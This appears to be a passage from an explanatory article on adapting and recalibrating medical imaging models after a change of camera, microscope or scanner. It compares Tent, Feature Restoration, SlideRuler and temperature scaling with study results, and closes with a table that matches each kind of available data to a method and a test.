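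In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent on CIFAR-10 images with 15 corruptions at five severities. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but re-estimating the normalization statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so the entropy loss added only 1.1 points. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method harmed accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, nearly all of them mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

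Tent can also make a model give the same answer for every image. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network on tissue from one hospital and adapted it to others. The table shows the share of patches it called normal:

| New hospital | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
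| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 5, the network's embeddings of most tumour patches already lay among those of normal tissue, and making its predictions more confident moved the remaining ones towards normal tissue too. Nielen and colleagues therefore give each image a weight that falls as its predicted class becomes more common. Average balanced accuracy over all pairs of hospitals was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the weights.

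Their correction has a weakness when one class really is more common for a while. On corrupted ImageNet pictures that arrived class by class, one network scored 39.8% without adaptation and 53.0% with Tent. With the weights, it scored 56.2% or 42.2%, depending on how quickly the method updated its estimate of the class shares. A developer without labels could not easily tell which setting was better.

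### Restoring the old features

Feature Restoration, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, tries to give the final classifier the same features it received before. It doesn't need the original images, but developers must prepare for it before the model leaves their hands:

1. After training, record a histogram of every feature and of every output score over the training images, and store these histograms with the model.
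2. At the clinic, compute the same histograms from unlabelled photographs taken with the new camera.
3. Adjust the feature extractor to make the new histograms match the stored ones. Leave the final classifier alone.
4. Start with the earliest layers, and release later ones for adjustment one block at a time.

The histograms use soft bins, in which a value near a boundary counts partly towards both neighbouring bins. This lets the counts change smoothly as the network changes, so ordinary gradient-based training works. For a stored histogram p and a new one q, the loss is the symmetric KL divergence,

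½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

added up over all features and output scores. Suppose a feature has two bins, with stored shares of 80% and 20%. If the new shares are 50% and 50%, the loss is 0.21. If training moves them to 75% and 25%, it falls below 0.01.

The early layers are adjusted first because a change in brightness or blur mainly affects simple features such as edges. If those features are restored, the later layers can stay unchanged. In several of the team's experiments, adjusting the first two blocks was enough.

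These are some of the main results. The Camelyon17 columns give average accuracy at four new hospitals, with either 50 unlabelled images per class or all of the more than 15,000 available:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C calibration error | Camelyon17, 50 per class | Camelyon17, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57.8% | 28.2 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 80.4% | 11.2 | 83.7% | 84.0% |
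| Training on the model's own predictions | 82.5% | 17.5 | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Tent | 86.6% | 12.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Feature Restoration, all layers at once | 87.2% | 11.3 | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Feature Restoration, early layers first | 89.4% | 10.0 | 87.0% | 89.7% |

Feature Restoration had the biggest advantage where the original model had almost completely failed. On the most severe alteration in a test with handwritten characters, accuracy was 3.8% without correction, 3.7% with re-estimated statistics and 84.6% with Feature Restoration. Methods that rely on the model's predictions can't do much when nearly all of them are wrong. On Camelyon17, where re-estimation alone gave mostly correct predictions, training on those predictions worked slightly better than Feature Restoration if there were plenty of images.

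Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that matching each histogram separately doesn't guarantee that the features occur in the right combinations. They also chose their settings with labelled images from the new source, which a clinic may not have. Because the method matches distributions, it has the same weakness as re-estimation. If the two bins in the example stand for healthy and diseased eyes, and half the patients at the new clinic really are ill, the loss of 0.21 will push the network to make some of the diseased eyes look healthy.

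### Using the rest of the slide

SlideRuler, published in October 2026, estimates the correction from a single scan. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, developed it on SCORPION, the dataset in which Ryu and colleagues scanned ten regions of each slide on five scanners. Pairs of scans show in which directions the scanners move the embeddings. To correct one region of a new slide, SlideRuler then does the following:

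1. For each of the other nine regions, find the eight most similar regions from the original scanner, ignoring the directions in which scanners differ.
2. Measure how far the region lies from the average of these eight along the scanner directions.
3. Take the median of the nine displacements. A formula learned from the paired scans turns it into a prediction for the region of interest.
4. Subtract the predicted displacement from that region's embedding.

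If the median displacement in one direction is 1.0 and the formula predicts 0.9 for the region of interest, a value of 3.4 becomes 2.5. The encoder doesn't change, and the method doesn't require knowing which scanner made the scan.

With two encoders, SlideRuler brought embeddings 16% to 39% closer to those of the same tissue on the original scanner. The lower figure comes from a scanner that Hou and Huang kept out of training. Regions from other slides on the same scanner worked nearly as well, so only 6% to 9% of this improvement depended on using the same slide. For one encoder, a simple linear correction brought the embeddings closer on average than SlideRuler did. But on unfamiliar scanners, the linear correction moved 20% of that encoder's regions noticeably further away, compared with 3% for SlideRuler.

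SlideRuler needs paired scans for training, and it assumes that a scanner affects different regions of a slide in a related way. Hou and Huang haven't tested whether it improves diagnoses. Bringing embeddings from different scanners closer together doesn't guarantee better diagnoses, as Wilm and colleagues found with skin tumours.

### Recalibrating with a few labelled cases

If the model still ranks patients well, correcting its probabilities may be enough. Temperature scaling divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant T. For two classes, a score of 3 gives a probability of 95%. With T = 2, the score becomes 1.5 and the probability 82%. This reduces overconfidence without changing which class is most probable. Adding a constant to the scores can correct a rise or fall shared by all of them. In the earlier example of a scanner that lowered every score by 0.2, adding 0.2 would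 restore all eight decisions.

The labelled cases have to come from the new instrument. In the blood-cell study, rescaling with images from the original microscope barely helped, but fitting a temperature with labels from each new dataset lowered the calibration error from 35 points to 7. Class-balanced re-standardisation without labels lowered it to 29.

A few hundred cases can be enough because recalibration estimates only one or two numbers. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen eyes are diseased, the estimated share has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to correct an average prediction that is 20 points too low, but not one that is 3 points too low. The eyes must be a random sample of the clinic's patients, because if staff label mostly difficult or suspicious cases, the corrected probabilities will be wrong for everyone else. The probabilities will also become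 wrong if the share of diseased patients later changes. This kind of recalibration cannot improve the AUC.

Labels can also guide changes inside the model. In *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a method that adapted the model using a few labelled images consistently outperformed Tent on the photographs and artwork in PACS.

### Realistic streams of data

Most tests of adaptation present images in random order, with every class equally common. A clinic might instead see mostly healthy people on a screening day and mostly ill ones the next. Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026), in *GoTTA be Diverse*, tested adaptation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in which similar classes of picture arrived together and the corruption changed over time:

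| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% |
| Re-estimated statistics, each batch as it arrives | 24.8% |
| Tent | 14.8% |
| Re-estimated statistics, 32 stored images balanced by predicted class | 72.5% |
| Re-estimated statistics, 32 most recent images | 72.6% |
| Re-estimated statistics, 32 stored images chosen for balance and variety | 76.1% |

Tent had left the model little better than guessing, which would give 10%. Storing a small set of images greatly improved re-estimation but hardly helped Tent, which never exceeded 16% with any of the sets of 32. The most recent images worked as well as the class-balanced ones, so class balance can't be the only reason that storing images helped. *ADVMEM* (2025) found that existing methods also struggle with successive video frames, which are nearly identical. A clinic that takes several photographs of each eye would have a milder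 form of the same problem.

In pathology, adaptation often changes little. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) ran 16 adaptation methods on five networks. For 13 of the methods, the average AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Re-estimating the statistics lowered it by 0.016, which understates the harm because three of the five networks don't use batch normalisation and couldn't be affected. Eastwood and colleagues found a large gain on tissue from the same collection, but they measured accuracy, which can improve greatly while the AUC stays the same.

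A stable AUC can also hide worse calibration. In 54 of Bahumanya and colleagues' runs, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 5 points. LAME and T3A, two methods that leave the feature extractor unchanged, caused 51 of these failures. Neither method changed the heat maps of the image areas behind each prediction, so a pathologist inspecting them would have seen nothing wrong.

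Published rankings of adaptation methods are a poor guide for other reasons too. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) found that the rankings change when developers must choose settings without labels. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) added time limits to tests on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The method that most often won without a limit lost in 211 of 240 timed tests. Time limits matter less for an eye clinic than for a robot that must act on each picture immediately.

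### Choosing a correction

A clinic should usually adapt the model once, freeze it and test that version before using it. If the model keeps changing with every batch, the clinic will be using an untested version on its patients. Staff should also keep the original model so that they can return to it and compare both versions on the same images.

| Available data | Method to try | Test to rerun |
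|---|---|---|
| File information only | No correction; keep using the old camera until paired photographs exist | Paired capture with both cameras |
| The same reference samples on both instruments | Calibration transfer, or a colour conversion for cameras | Paired capture with specimens not used to fit the conversion |
| Unlabelled images, with classes about as common as in training | Re-estimated statistics, or Feature Restoration if the developers stored histograms | Accuracy and calibration on labelled images from the new instrument |
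| Unlabelled images, with different or unknown class frequencies | Class-balanced re-standardisation, or re-estimation in early layers only | Sensitivity for each class at several realistic frequencies, in the order patients arrive |
| One new slide, and paired scans from earlier slides | SlideRuler or a simple linear correction | Agreement between scanners and diagnostic accuracy on new slides |
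| A few hundred labelled cases from the new instrument, with the AUC still high | Recalibration of the scores | Calibration, sensitivity and specificity on other labelled patients |
| Labelled cases, with a much lower AUC | Retraining or fine-tuning that includes the new images | The full set of tests, including the old instruments |
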